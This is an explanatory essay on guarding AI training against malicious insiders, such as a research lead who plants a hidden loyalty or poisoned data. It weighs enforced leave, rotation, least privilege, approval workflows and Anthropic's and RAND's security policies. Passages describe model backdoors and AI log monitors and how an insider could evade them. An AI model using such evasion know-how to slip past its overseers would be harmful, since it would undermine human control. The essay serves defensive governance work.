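For now, AI seems more useful for narrower jobs, such as checking whether a code change matches its declaration or helping a reviewer understand unfamiliar code. A model from another developer would be safer than one the research lead can alter, but the company would have to either share some secrets with a competitor or run an open model on its own machines.

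A company can test its reviewers by copying Google's exercise. It could ask volunteers to make unauthorised changes to a private copy of the training system, then count how many of these the reviewers find and how many honest changes they wrongly suspect. Some of the volunteers should be senior researchers working on their own part of the system, so that the test is realistic.

### Staff privacy

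When an article about OpenAI's internal affairs appears, the company's security team reportedly gives the text to a version of ChatGPT that can read internal documents and employees' Slack messages and emails. The system then suggests possible sources of the leak, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT*. The story comes from one unnamed person cited by The Information, and it's unclear whether the method has caught anyone.

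This kind of search could discourage people from raising concerns. An engineer who thinks a research lead is tampering with a model might first want to ask a friend whether the evidence makes sense. If the engineer expects software to scan the message, they may say nothing, or use a private phone and leave the company with no record. The company could then lose a warning that it would not have found in its logs, like the colleague's report in the NSA case.

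Logging changes to a training system is much less intrusive, because it covers only work on the company's most sensitive equipment. It could still make researchers avoid unusual experiments. For instance, someone who trains a disloyal model to test the company's audits will set off alerts. Declaring the experiment in advance protects both the researcher and the company, as long as reviewers respond to alerts by asking what happened rather than accusing the researcher.

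*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* recommends that companies tell regulators in confidence how they monitor insiders and how many people they flag, within the limits of employment and privacy law. Companies should also tell staff what they record, how long they keep the entries and who can read them, which they can do without revealing exactly what triggers an alert.

Messages can help investigators establish a motive, as they did in Beijing. But the prosecutors there were investigating a known deletion, and didn't need software that had been reading everyone's messages beforehand. An AI company can also start with a suspicious change, and open someone's messages only after a person outside research has approved a written reason. Whoever searches the messages could misuse that access, as the NSA employees did when they looked up their partners, so the company should log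 these searches too.

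## Do enforced leave and rotation of duties work?

A reviewer who finds a strange log entry often has to ask the person who made it to explain it. Banks also use a cruder check that doesn't depend on anyone's explanation. They send an employee away for two weeks, cut off their access and have a colleague do the job. If the employee was hiding something that needed daily attention, the colleague may come across it.

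### Why embezzlers avoid holidays

A bank clerk who steals $10,000 from a customer's account has to alter the customer's next statement and be there to take the call if the customer asks about the balance. The California Department of Business Oversight, the state's banking regulator, gave this need to be present as its main reason for wanting bank staff to take two consecutive weeks off (*Two-Week Absence Policy*, 1985), though no state law required it. Jérôme Kerviel, who had to keep replacing his invented trades at Société Générale, avoided taking leave.

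The US Federal Reserve already considered such absences a basic safeguard, and it reminded banks of them in its *Supervisory Guidance on Required Absences from Sensitive Positions* (1996), after illegal activities caused significant trading losses. The guidance recommends that people in posts such as trading and wire transfers spend at least two consecutive weeks away from their duties, or longer if pending transactions need more time to clear. The bank should block their remote access and stop colleagues from carrying out their instructions. Most importantly, somebody else has to process their daily work.

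This is guidance rather than law. Banks may make exceptions if they document them, and smaller banks may rotate people between tasks instead. The guidance is still on the Federal Reserve's website, and an October 2025 revision removed only references to reputational risk.

India has binding rules, which it tightened after banks applied an earlier version badly. In its 2015 circular *Mandatory leave for employees posted in sensitive positions or areas of operation*, the Reserve Bank of India criticised the banks for this and listed risk modelling and model validation among the sensitive posts. People in those posts build and check a bank's statistical models, so they are probably the closest equivalent in banking to AI researchers.

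In 2018 a fraud of about 140 billion rupees (roughly $2 billion) came to light at Punjab National Bank. ThePrint's *Why RBI wants banks to send staff in sensitive roles* reports that some of the bank's officials had taken part. Money9's *Banks to send employees in sensitive positions on surprise leave* reports that employees involved in frauds had hidden the evidence before going on leave. Since 2021, Indian banks have had to put staff in sensitive posts on unannounced leave for at least ten working days every year. Under the current rules of the Reserve Bank of India (2025), people on leave keep access only to their ordinary company email, and auditors must thoroughly examine the decisions of anyone who did not take the leave.

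### A survey of 2,402 frauds

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) regularly surveys its members about frauds they have investigated. Its *Occupational Fraud 2026* covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories. About 27% of the victim organisations had job rotation or mandatory vacation. Their median loss was $65,000, compared with $128,000 at organisations with neither, and their median fraud lasted 8 months versus 12.

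These figures don't prove that leave and rotation halved the losses. Each investigator described only the largest case they had investigated in the period, so the survey leaves out undiscovered frauds and organisations that had no fraud, including any where leave deterred every potential thief. The survey could also make leave look worse than it is, because leave may expose some old and expensive frauds that would otherwise have stayed hidden.

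Organisations with enforced leave or rotation also tend to be larger. About 32% of organisations with at least 100 employees had one or both, compared with 8% of smaller ones. Size probably explains little of the difference in losses, since the median loss was $126,000 at the smallest organisations and between $100,000 and $123,000 at larger ones. Industry may explain more. Frauds at banks and other financial firms lasted a median of 8 months, and regulators press banks in particular to enforce leave.

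Careful organisations probably have many controls, so it is hard to tell how much any one of them reduces losses. ACFE found that each of the 18 controls it studied was associated with lower losses. Even organisations with employee support programmes lost 36% less than those without them, though their frauds lasted just as long.

Frauds by people who had refused to take vacations had a median loss of $250,000, compared with $104,000 for all cases. This fits the theory that some frauds need constant attention. But investigators are also more likely to notice refused vacations when a fraud lasts for years.

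The survey is also a poor guide to AI research, because it concerns people who enriched themselves at their employer's expense, and only 15 of them worked in research and development. It doesn't separate leave from rotation either, and the stronger studies all examine rotation. The case for enforced leave therefore rests mainly on bank supervisors' experience and on the fact that some schemes need daily attention.

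### Two weeks without Ana

RAND researchers include leave and rotation in the fourth of their five security levels for AI companies, but banking rules need some changes to suit a training team. Banks make the absence long enough for pending transactions to clear. A large pretraining run can last months, so two weeks would cover only part of it. The company could schedule leave for Ana, who maintains the imaginary team's training code, during two weeks in which a shorter post-training job starts, finishes and goes through evaluation.

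On the first day, an administrator suspends Ana's credentials and closes her open sessions, because Joshua Schulte used an open session to get back into the CIA's servers. The administrator also stops any AI agents and scheduled jobs that run under her name. Ana keeps her email, but her colleagues may not carry out instructions from her.

Ben runs the training code. If he gets stuck, he can ask Ana a question with a third person on the call, but he has to fix the problem himself. This is looser than the banking guidance, but a company with only one expert may have no alternative the first time. Meanwhile, a reviewer from outside the team lists everything Ben can't explain from the records.

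| What Ben might find | Possible innocent reason | What the reviewer should check |
|---|---|---|
| A scheduled job fails because it used Ana's credentials | She set it up in a hurry and never moved it to a team account | What the job has read and changed, and since when |
| Every run reads a data file that no record mentions | The file is left over from an old experiment | Where the text came from and whether anyone approved it |
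| The data filter ignores one source | The filter used to remove good text from that source | A sample of the text it let through |
| A colleague asks Ben for Ana's usual correction to a test score | The testing program has a known bug | Whether the original score was really wrong |
| Ana repaired the run by hand every week, but it now needs no repairs | The hardware happened to work well | What each of her repairs changed |

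Chance could easily explain the last of these findings, depending on how often Ana usually made repairs. If faults came at random and she usually made three repairs a week, two weeks without any would happen only about once in 400 times. If she usually made one a week, it would happen about once in seven times and give little reason for suspicion.

Most of the other findings will probably be innocent too, because busy engineers take shortcuts. The reviewer should copy any strange file or setting before Ben corrects it, so an investigator can examine the original later.

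Advance notice of her leave would give Ana time to write better instructions for Ben, but also time to hide evidence. To prepare Ben while limiting that risk, the company could train him throughout the year and tell Ana the date only the day before. She could still take a normal holiday at another time.

Managers will be tempted to cancel the leave whenever a release is close. India's rule about auditors offers a good way to discourage this. If the company decides it can't spare Ana, someone qualified should examine all her changes from the past year, which could take more effort than managing without her for two weeks.

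### Changes that need no upkeep

The main weakness of enforced leave is that a change trained into a model needs no upkeep. If Ana added 250 poisoned documents to the training data in March, their effect is already in the weights when she goes on leave in June. Ben, covering for her, could run every job correctly and find nothing wrong.

Suppose one scheme in five needs regular attention and a two-week absence exposes half of those, or 10% of all schemes. If the company thought there was a 1% chance that Ana had tampered with a model, finding nothing would lower this only to about 0.9%. These numbers are invented, but the company should not take an uneventful absence as evidence that a model is safe.

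Leave is more likely to expose a lead who edits test results every week or has to plant text in the data for each new model. Even then, a patient lead could stop for two weeks and start again.

The company could get more out of the absence by retesting the model while Ana is away. If the model gives a strange answer, the evaluators have to investigate it without her explanation. A hidden behaviour would still be just as hard to find, and a company with independent evaluators could run the same tests while Ana was at work.

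### What happens when people expect a successor

Under rotation, a new person takes over the job for months or years, which leaves much more time to discover problems. The best evidence that this changes behaviour comes from *Information and Incentives Inside the Firm* (Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini, 2008), which studied a multinational bank in Argentina. The bank usually moved its loan officers to new borrowers after three years. Officers rated each borrower's risk every month, and an officer who had managed a borrower for years had a reason to hide bad news, because it reflected badly on the officer.

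At the end of a loan officer's second year with a borrower, firms rated 2 defaulted no more often than firms rated 1, after allowing for other banks' opinions of the same firms. At the end of the third year, when a successor was likely to arrive soon, the default rate was 28 percentage points higher for firms rated 2. The ratings also became more accurate when the officer ended up staying, so expecting a successor was enough to improve them. Officers had good reason to report bad news before a successor could, since it harmed their careers two to four times as much if the successor revealed it.

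This is much stronger evidence than the survey, because the three-year date did not depend on how the officer or the borrower had behaved. Hertzberg and colleagues also checked ratings that a computer program calculated without the officers' judgement, and found no similar change in the third year.

However, rotation had no effect on the oldest quarter of the officers, perhaps because their reputations were already secure. Research leads are in a similar position, so the prospect of a successor may influence them less than it does junior staff.

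Rotation can also make people careless. *Costs of Job Rotation* (Bhowal, Subramanian and Tantri, 2020) studied one-year crop loans at an Indian bank, where officers also moved after about three years. The farmers had no financial records, so officers relied on their own judgement. Loans made in the last six months of an officer's expected posting were 10% more likely to default than earlier ones, and loans made in the last month were 22% more likely. Bhowal and colleagues concluded that officers took less care over loans that a successor would have to collect, because the bank couldn't tell which of the two was to blame for a default. But near the end of their postings, officers also became less willing to lend to people who had defaulted before, which a successor could check in the bank's records.

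An AI company should expect something similar. Before handing over to Ben, Ana might tidy up an unapproved data file because he could find it. She might also take less care in choosing data to improve a model that he will have to finish. The company can reduce this problem by rotating people after a model is finished rather than in the middle of a run, so that one person remains responsible for each result.

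Rotating the reviewers may be easier than rotating the experts. *Staff rotation as an anti-corruption policy*, a laboratory experiment by Abbink, found significantly less bribery when officials and potential bribers got new partners every round. *Committed to Reciprocate on a Bribe or Blow the Whistle*, by Fisar, Krčál and colleagues (2020), found that rotation made officials less likely to accept bribes but did not change how many firms offered them. Ana is unlikely to bribe anyone, but a colleague who has approved her changes for three years may have become a friend or owe her favours. The company could give her a new reviewer every few months without losing any of her expertise, provided it has enough people who understand her code.

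Moving Ana herself is more disruptive. Rotation spreads her knowledge and makes the company less dependent on her, but her successor will be slower at first, and she may be much less useful in her new post. As a compromise, Ana and Ben could first swap jobs on a small model, where their mistakes would do little harm. A company could also limit rotation to the parts of the system that only one person can repair.

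### Removing old permissions

Rotation can give one person too much access, which is the problem it is meant to solve. Suppose Dina starts in evaluation, moves to the reward code a year later and then joins the data team. If nobody removes her old permissions, she can now alter the data, the reward and the tests. Each of her three managers gave her reasonable access, but nobody decided that she should have all of it.

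The safest approach is to treat every move as though Dina had left the company and a new employee had arrived. Before she gets write access in her new post, an administrator should remove all her old permissions, starting with any right to approve changes or grant access. Her group memberships, personal keys and control of scheduled jobs should go too. The administrator should also close her open sessions and change any passwords she shared with her old team. Her new permissions should come from a standard list for the post, because copying her predecessor's account could give her permissions left over from that person's earlier jobs.

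Dina may need to help her successor for a while, so the company can let her read the old team's files for 30 days. This access ends automatically unless she makes a new request. Someone outside both teams should then compare everything her account can do with the list for her new post, and test that the account can no longer change the old files.

Dina would still know the hidden tests after moving to the reward code, even if an administrator removed her access to them. Kerviel likewise knew how trades were checked when he became a trader, because checking them had been his job. The evaluation team should therefore replace the hidden tests before Dina starts. If Chen moves from training to evaluation, he should start with the next model so that he isn't testing his own work.

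## Can privileges be narrowed without slowing research?

Dina loses little when an administrator removes her old permissions, because she has moved to another job. Ana's permissions are harder to narrow, since she uses them every week and a delay could leave thousands of chips idle. But most of her work is reading results, running experiments and restarting failed jobs, which can't harm the model that users will eventually get. A company can leave her access for nearly all of this work unchanged if it separates the work from the few actions that change a model meant for release.

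### Reading widely, writing narrowly

Suppose a model's coding score falls after post-training and Ana wants to know why. She may need to read the pretraining data, the reward code and the logs from both stages, but she doesn't need to edit any of them. Her account could therefore have read access to files at every stage and write access only to her own workspace. If she finds a fault in the reward code, she proposes a correction to Ben.

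*Design for Least Privilege*, a chapter by Barrett, Joyner and colleagues in a book by Google engineers, recommends sorting access by what someone can do as well as by how sensitive the material is. In its example, anyone in the company may read public data, only groups with a business purpose may read sensitive data, and nobody has permanent access to the most sensitive data. The chapter rates the power to bypass controls, for instance by reducing what a system logs, as high risk even for public data. An AI company should likewise worry about who can turn off logging on a cluster, even if that cluster runs only minor experiments.

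Barrett and colleagues also defend letting engineers read most of the company's source code. Engineers learn from it and fix bugs outside their own area, and bad code is more likely to be noticed. Similarly, if more people can read the training data and reward code, more people can question them. The company still has to hide a few things from the people who write the data and code, such as the evaluators' tests. It may also want to restrict access to its most valuable algorithms, because anyone who can read them could leak them.

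### A separate area for experiments

Ana wants to try ten mixtures of training data. She copies a checkpoint into an experimental area, where she can change the weights, data and reward code without asking anyone. The data, code and checkpoints of the next public model are in a release area, which she can read but not change.

Nine of the ten mixtures fail. Ana submits the recipe for the tenth: the code, the settings and a list of data files with their hashes. Ben reads it, tests it on a small model and approves it. The release system then trains the public model from the approved files. It never accepts weights from Ana's private copy, because Ben couldn't tell what else she had trained into them.

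Google's *Binary Authorization for Borg* (2024) describes a similar approach for ordinary software. Borg runs Google's programs in its data centres. Changes to most code need approval from at least one engineer other than the author. An isolated system then builds the program and signs a certificate listing what went into it. Before starting a job that can use sensitive data, Borg checks that the job meets the rules for its service, even if the person starting it has permission. Another check runs at least once a day to find jobs that break the current rules.

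Settings go through the same review as code. This would matter in training too, because changing one number can mean a model trains on a data file ten times instead of once. Changes to the review rules also require review, so an engineer can't avoid the check by quietly relaxing it.

Google allows development jobs without sensitive data to run with fewer controls. It also concedes that human review before each deployment doesn't suit machine learning development, which involves repeated small changes. It uses other controls there but doesn't describe them. Frequent changes are a good reason to exempt experiments from human review, but a weaker reason to exempt the final recipe, which changes much less often.

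Experimental work can still end up in a released model. An experimental model may turn out so well that the company wants to release it. The company can repeat a few days of post-training from an approved recipe, but it can't realistically repeat months of pretraining, so any large run that might lead to a product should follow the release rules from its first day. Experimental models may also write training data for released ones. If Ana's private model writes 5,000 sample answers for the public one, those answers could pass on a hidden preference. The company should have an approved model write the answers again, or review them as carefully as data from outside.

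Separate areas may also need separate machines. Google runs its least trusted jobs on different machines from its sensitive ones, and acknowledges that isolated groups of machines are harder to use fully. It reduces the unused capacity by letting jobs with some extra safeguards run in either group. An AI company short of chips could share machines between the two areas and separate only the accounts and storage. But a flaw in the software that keeps jobs apart could then expose the release model.

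### How Google grants access for a few hours

Sometimes Ana has to work on the release system itself. In June 2024, Google described how it handles the same problem with the engineers who keep its services running. It wanted to limit their access but thought removing it completely might be impractical, because they must be able to make repairs.

An engineer on such a team is eligible for a powerful role but doesn't normally hold it. To use it, the engineer must give a business reason, and another authorised person must approve. For sufficiently sensitive services, the reason must refer to an ongoing emergency. The role expires automatically after a limited time, typically less than a day, and Google logs what the engineer does while holding it.

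Most work doesn't require even this, because engineers send their commands through a program called a safe proxy. When an engineer asks to stop a job, the proxy logs the request and checks that the engineer belongs to the right group. Because stopping a job is risky, the proxy waits for a designated colleague to approve, then runs the command and returns the result. It runs safe commands, such as listing a job's memory use, without waiting for approval.

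Approving one command is also safer than approving a day's access because, as Barrett and colleagues point out, the approver can be much more confident about what they are authorising. Ben knows what will happen if he approves "restart the run from step 196,000", but if he approves four hours of unrestricted access for Ana, he has to trust whatever she does with it.

For the imaginary training team, the rules might look like this.

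| What Ana wants to do | Rule |
|---|---|
| Read losses, logs and ordinary test results | No approval |
| Change anything in her private copy | No approval |
| Restart the release run from a saved checkpoint | No approval, but Ben gets a notice |
| Change the release model's data, settings or reward code | A qualified colleague approves the exact change |
| Log in directly to the release machines | A colleague approves four hours' access to repair a stated fault |
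| Change who has access | Two people outside research make the change |

Google introduced its restrictions gradually. It first logged and centrally controlled direct connections to its machines, then stopped most engineers from connecting without a colleague's approval, and built narrow tools to replace direct connections for common tasks. It went beyond logging because people can evade detection, and because detection comes only after the action. An AI company could follow the same order, because it could use the logs to find the commands its researchers use most and build tools for those first.

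Google estimates that its programme for limiting people's direct access to live systems could have prevented or mitigated about 13% of the outages it evaluated. This is the company's own estimate and concerns accidents more than sabotage, but it suggests that narrower access can make up for some of the time it takes. However, someone has to maintain the proxies, a mistake in their rules can block legitimate work, and engineers may resent losing direct access.

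These are also Google's rules for running services, where most tasks are familiar. A researcher is more likely to need a command nobody anticipated. When Google's engineers need an unusual command, they can ask a colleague to approve it, which is slower but doesn't stop the work.

Requiring a colleague's approval gives little protection if the colleague is afraid to refuse. Barrett and colleagues warn that an engineer may approve a suspicious request because it comes from a manager, a senior engineer, or someone standing over their desk. They suggest letting approvers refer a request to a security team afterwards, or having someone independent audit a share of approvals. An AI company could also have software pick the approver from several qualified people, so that Ana can't always ask the most compliant one.

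### Emergency access

At 3 a.m. the release run fails because of a bug in the training code, and restarting doesn't help. Ben is asleep. Ana can wait, or she can use emergency access to run an unreviewed fix.

Google lets engineers use emergency access to most services without a colleague's approval. The engineer has to give a reason, and the system saves a copy of the code and alerts the central security team and the team responsible for the service. Emergency access to the services on which all the others depend, such as the one that manages identities, does require a colleague's approval. The one exception is for a fault that locks everyone out. Google keeps the keys for that case offline in tamper-resistant hardware and records the whole session.

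Barrett and colleagues describe Google teams reviewing the past week's emergency access at their regular meetings. Teammates know the work well enough to notice when someone keeps opening a resource they don't need. The team also learns which repairs happen so often that it should build a normal tool for them. If emergency access becomes routine, people stop paying attention to the alerts. Barrett and colleagues also caution that a knowledgeable insider can easily get around many session-recording systems, so a narrow command is safer than an open session even in an emergency.

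Reviewing a change after it is made suits model training better than many live services. A bad command on a live service can delete a customer's data within seconds, but an altered model can't affect the public until the company releases it. The release system can therefore save a checkpoint just before Ana's correction and block the release of every later checkpoint until Ben has reviewed her code. If he rejects it eight hours later, the company goes back to the saved checkpoint and loses eight hours of training, which is expensive but no worse than leaving the chips idle during the review.

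This works only if the emergency change can't affect anything else. If the same code can edit the log or overwrite old checkpoints, Ben's review may come too late. Staff may be using the unreleased model internally, so the bar should cover them too.

### The price of a two-hour wait

The research time lost to approvals depends mostly on how many changes need one. Suppose 50 researchers each work 40 hours and make ten changes a week. If all 500 changes need approval, each approval takes two hours, and researchers do nothing while they wait, they lose 1,000 of their 2,000 hours. If only the 5% of changes that affect a release model need approval, they lose 50 hours.

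| Changes that need approval | Wait for each | Hours lost per week | Share of working time |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 500 | 2 hours | 1,000 | 50% |
| All 500 | 10 minutes | 83 | 4.2% |
| 25 | 8 hours | 200 | 10% |
| 25 | 2 hours | 50 | 2.5% |

Even if reviewers spent only ten minutes on each change, approving all 500 would cause more total delay than approving 25 with a two-hour wait for each. Ten minutes is also too short to judge a serious change to the reward code.

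The example exaggerates the loss by assuming that researchers stop working. Most would read a paper or start another experiment, though switching between tasks also takes time. But the example leaves out the reviewers' time. At half an hour per change, reviewing everything would take 250 hours a week, the equivalent of more than six full-time researchers. Reviewing 25 changes would take 12.5 hours.

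The cost of waiting for approval also includes idle chips. If a release run on 10,000 chips stops for two hours, the wait wastes $40,000 at an illustrative price of $2 per chip per hour. A company should therefore let researchers restart runs without approval and have them get planned changes approved before the run needs them.

The average also doesn't show how unevenly the waiting may be spread. If five research leads make all 25 of the release changes, each waits ten hours a week, or a quarter of their working time, while the other 45 researchers don't wait at all. So a policy that takes up 2.5% of the company's working hours could still provoke strong objections from the people the company least wants to annoy. The company could shorten their waits by having a reviewer on call, as it already has an engineer on call for broken runs.

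Finally, the example leaves out the benefits of approvals. A reviewer who catches a mistake before a long training run could save more time than a month of approvals takes.

### Surveys of software teams

The best-known figures on the drawbacks of requiring approval come from DevOps Research and Assessment (DORA), a research programme that surveys people who build and run software. DORA's *Accelerate State of DevOps 2019* (2019) sorted almost 1,000 respondents into four groups by how quickly they delivered changes, how often those changes failed and how fast they recovered. The lowest-performing group typically released changes between once a month and once every six months, and 46–60% of those changes caused problems. The highest-performing group released changes several times a day, and 0–15% of them caused problems.

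Respondents were 2.6 times more likely to be in the lowest group if significant changes needed formal approval from a senior manager or an outside body, such as a change advisory board. DORA also found no evidence that formal approval was associated with fewer failed changes. An earlier book by DORA's founders reported the same pattern, according to Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking*, but the book adds little independent support because it comes from the same research programme.

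These are correlations, and failures could lead to approval boards as well as the reverse. DORA notes that organisations often respond to bad releases by adding approvals. Companies with more than 5,000 employees also performed worse, and they tend to have heavier procedures along with many other problems.

The failure rate is also the wrong measure of sabotage, because it counts only changes that disrupt a service and need repair. A change that gave a model a secret loyalty without disrupting anything would count as a success.

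DORA agrees that nobody should control a process from end to end, and it doesn't recommend letting people approve their own changes. It suggests that a teammate review each change while the work is still in progress, with automatic tests to catch common faults. Its findings count against sending Ana's changes to a distant committee, but not against asking Ben to read them. DORA's *Streamlining change approval* adds that people far from the work may not understand what a change will do, and warns against treating all changes the same way.

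A teammate's review is probably enough for ordinary release changes. But teammates may depend on Ana for promotion, so the company could add a reviewer from another model's team for changes to the reward code and the final recipe, though approval would take longer.

Slow approval may also make review worse. DORA found that additional approvals were associated with larger, less frequent releases, which failed more often. A researcher who expects to wait two hours for each request has a reason to combine ten changes into one request, which makes it harder for Ben to notice a bad change.

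### The cost of secrecy

Limiting what researchers may read causes a different problem, because it stops them from building on one another's ideas. Some evidence comes from the Second World War, when the US patent office ordered the inventors behind more than 11,000 patent applications, about one in 25 of those filed, to keep their inventions secret. It lifted most of the orders in November 1945.

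*The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) found that companies with many secret patents moved their patenting into other fields, an effect that lasted until at least 1960. Later patents were also less likely to cite inventions that had been secret for a long time. Gross concluded that a generation of follow-on inventions was missing. *Fact of the Week* (2019), from the American think tank ITIF, cites an earlier version of the research, which found that secret patents filed in 1945 received 15% more citations than those filed in 1940. An invention from 1940 could have stayed secret for five years, while most of those from 1945 became public within months.

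The secrecy worked, in that new technical terms from the secret patents rarely appeared in print until after the war. But it hid inventions from the whole economy and kept companies from selling them. Inside an AI company, other teams can still use an algorithm they aren't allowed to read, and the company can still profit from it. The loss of follow-on ideas is therefore probably smaller, though it could be serious if the person shut out would have had the next idea.

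The patent study is evidence about read access, not write access. A researcher who can read a recipe can still improve on it without being able to change the release model.

### RAND's five levels

In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe what an AI company would have to do to protect its best ideas from theft. They define five levels of security, each matched to a stronger attacker, but don't recommend which level a company should choose.

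They illustrate the levels with a researcher who is choosing training data and needs to know how another team's secret training recipe responds to different kinds of data. With only basic security, she could open the full recipe herself. The table shows how she would get her answer at the higher levels.

| Level | Strongest attacker it should resist | Main restriction on access | How the researcher gets her answer |
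|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Individual professional hackers | Teams share sensitive work only with those who need it | Her manager asks the other team's lead, who sends a summary |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Administrators get just-in-time access, and formal compartments separate projects | The other team prepares a summary without the recipe itself, and the system logs the transfer |
| 4 | Leading states' ordinary operations | No one person can open the most sensitive material alone | Two people approve the summary, and a hidden mark identifies her copy if it leaks |
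| 5 | The most capable states' top-priority operations | Nobody works in more than one top compartment | Two people she can't identify write the summary, a security officer checks it, and staff deliver it on removable media |

At level 3, an administrator's access expires after a set period, much as it does at Google. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect the restrictions to become noticeable at this level, but think companies could manage them. By level 5, staff might have to live on site, and a researcher who changed compartments might have to wait before starting the new job.

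Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call the level 5 rule against spanning compartments "particularly challenging" for AI research, because researchers often need to combine ideas from several fields. Combining those ideas is a research lead's job. A lead who saw that a fault in post-training came from the pretraining data would have to send a question through an intermediary and wait for a summary. If the summary left out the important detail, the lead might have to ask several times.

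The framework relies on expert judgement rather than measured delays. Only one of its 20 workshop participants listed AI research as their expertise, while eight listed security engineering or security leadership. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues later also sought comments from people attending the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. The experts disagreed over whether the measures that would harm productivity most were worth the costs, which depends on how valuable a particular company's ideas are. Those who wanted strong security generally accepted that it would be expensive, and those who stressed the expense accepted that the threat was real.

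The framework is entirely about theft, so a company worried about tampering should adopt only parts of it. Temporary access and two-person approval work against both theft and tampering if they cover changing files as well as reading them. Strict compartments could make tampering easier, because a reviewer confined to one stage could miss a harmful change split between two stages.

### Who still sees the whole?

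Compartments can also concentrate power. Suppose 48 of the 50 researchers see only their own part of a model, and two leads see everything. The 48 know too little to question how the parts fit together, so they have to trust the leads. The leads may also decide who learns what. General Groves held this kind of position in the Manhattan Project. Banerjee and Aarne accept the same drawback in their proposal to divide up the data filter.

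The best reply is to restrict write access much more than read access. If all 50 people can read the release model's data and code, the two leads have no special knowledge, and any of the others could notice a strange change. The leads also need approval to change the data or code. They therefore have less power than they would under compartments, and much less than at a company where they can edit everything.

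A company that does need compartments can still separate knowledge from control. It could let someone see every stage without being able to change any of them, and have the access lists managed by people who can't read the research. At RAND's level 5, for example, the staff who pass requests between compartments may know about the requests but not their technical content.

Software can also combine the parts so that nobody has to see them all. At level 3, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues want systems to assemble sensitive components only when a job needs them, then restrict access to the result. But anyone who can rewrite the assembling program could alter the whole model. Changes to that program would need a second person's approval, like changes to the reward code.

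Giving more people read access does make theft more likely, since any of the 50 could describe a secret algorithm to a competitor. The company could restrict access to only the few ideas it most fears losing and leave the rest of the data and code open to its researchers. It should let at least one qualified person outside the leads' teams read everything in each restricted part, including the leads' own changes.

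## Do company policies and laws cover insiders with this much access?

A company that requires researchers to check with a colleague before changing a release model can later drop that rule, unless it has promised the rule publicly or a law requires it. Leading developers publish safety policies for their most capable models, and California, New York and the European Union now regulate those models. The promise about insiders in Anthropic's 2025 policy, however, covered only theft and excluded the people with the most access.

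### The insiders Anthropic excluded

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) included a security standard called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Anthropic uses ASL-3 protections for models that could significantly help people with basic scientific training make chemical or biological weapons. The standard was meant to protect those models' weights from theft by criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and the company's own employees, among others.

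In May 2025 Anthropic amended a footnote in its policy to exclude "sophisticated" insiders. Until then it had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The policy defined a basic insider as someone with no access to systems that process model weights, and a sophisticated insider as someone who had permanent access or could request temporary access, regardless of skill. Ana would have counted as sophisticated on her first day, even if she didn't know how to steal anything.

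The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) explains the exclusion. The company was mainly worried about large numbers of people using an unguarded model to make weapons, and thought these people were more likely to bypass a model's safeguards than to steal it. Few employees could steal a model, so excluding them changed the risk very little. This is a reasonable argument about terrorism, but it doesn't apply to an employee who alters a model without stealing it.

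Anthropic first called protection against sophisticated insiders unwarranted, but by February 2026 it was saying it couldn't yet provide it. In a risk report quoted in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, the company wrote that defending against these insiders "requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved". Both reasons may be true, but the second is more worrying for anyone who relies on the models.

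These employees could still face other checks despite the exclusion. Anthropic's website still includes non-binding security plans from October 2024 (Anthropic, 2026). Staff would get only temporary access to model weights, after giving a reason and getting another employee's approval. Researchers would use tools that didn't expose the weights directly, and fake weights would serve as bait for intruders. These controls would restrict the same people the standard later excluded, but Anthropic didn't promise that the controls would be enough.

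### Who counts as an insider?

The definition also caused a public argument. In *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, Habryka (2025) pointed out that Anthropic's models run in data centres belonging to Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Habryka argued that a corporate espionage team could take the weights from the machines if an executive at one of those companies ordered it. Anthropic had promised to protect against such teams.

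Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied ASL-3 protections in cloud data centres too. He later said the May exclusion dealt with the objection. Another Anthropic employee read "insiders" as including people at partner companies with authorised access. Habryka said this reading would exclude 2,000 to 3,000 people, while the readers he had consulted expected 50 to 100. The employee doubted that thousands of people at partner companies had authorised access to the weights.

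Habryka seems right about the wording, because the policy defined sophisticated insiders by their access to systems that process weights, and a data centre's staff can reach those systems even if they aren't permitted to copy anything. But he estimated only about a 6% chance that any of the three companies would consider such a theft worth the risk within a year.

Defining the exclusion by access also means that Anthropic's promise covers fewer people as the danger grows. If the company gave 50 more employees access to the systems that process weights, the promise would cover 50 fewer people.

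### What Anthropic promises now

Version 3.4, in force since July 2026, has a much broader passage on insiders, which applies once AI can dramatically speed up research, including research on AI itself. Anthropic recommends that developers then make a strong argument that even malicious insiders "with maximal levels of access" would not become significantly more able to cause a catastrophe. The argument has to allow for unauthorised changes to models. Making that case would probably require compartments, controls or monitoring that restrict everyone, including the chief executive and the "most privileged technical employees".

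That closely describes a research lead with access to every stage. But it is a recommendation for the whole industry, and Anthropic doesn't commit to following it if others don't. The company reasons that if careful developers paused while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace.

Anthropic promises to act on its recommendations in two circumstances, and it decides whether either applies. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match its most capable models, it will delay development as needed until it can make the strong argument. If every competitor with such models can make a strong argument of its own, Anthropic will match its competitors' overall safety.

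Concern about competitors is a better reason to avoid promising a long pause than to avoid promising a second approver. A company that paused for six months could lose its lead. Having a colleague review the few changes that affect a release model would take only a small share of researchers' time, so a company could do it whatever its competitors did.

Anthropic's own plans are more modest. It intends to reach what it calls an "eyes on everything" state, in which it keeps central logs of all critical AI development. AI systems would search the logs for worrying behaviour by staff, and for training data or processes that conflict with the constitution, the public document describing how Anthropic's models should behave. Checking the training data and processes could reveal a secret loyalty, unless the lead who planted it also controls the logs or the AI system reading them. The policy doesn't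 specify who will control either, and Anthropic describes its detailed safety goals as public targets rather than hard commitments.

These provisions became more pressing in November 2026. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told US regulators it had met the threshold for automated research. It based that claim on its overall progress and the models it expected to build. A day earlier, it had said its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably had not crossed the threshold.

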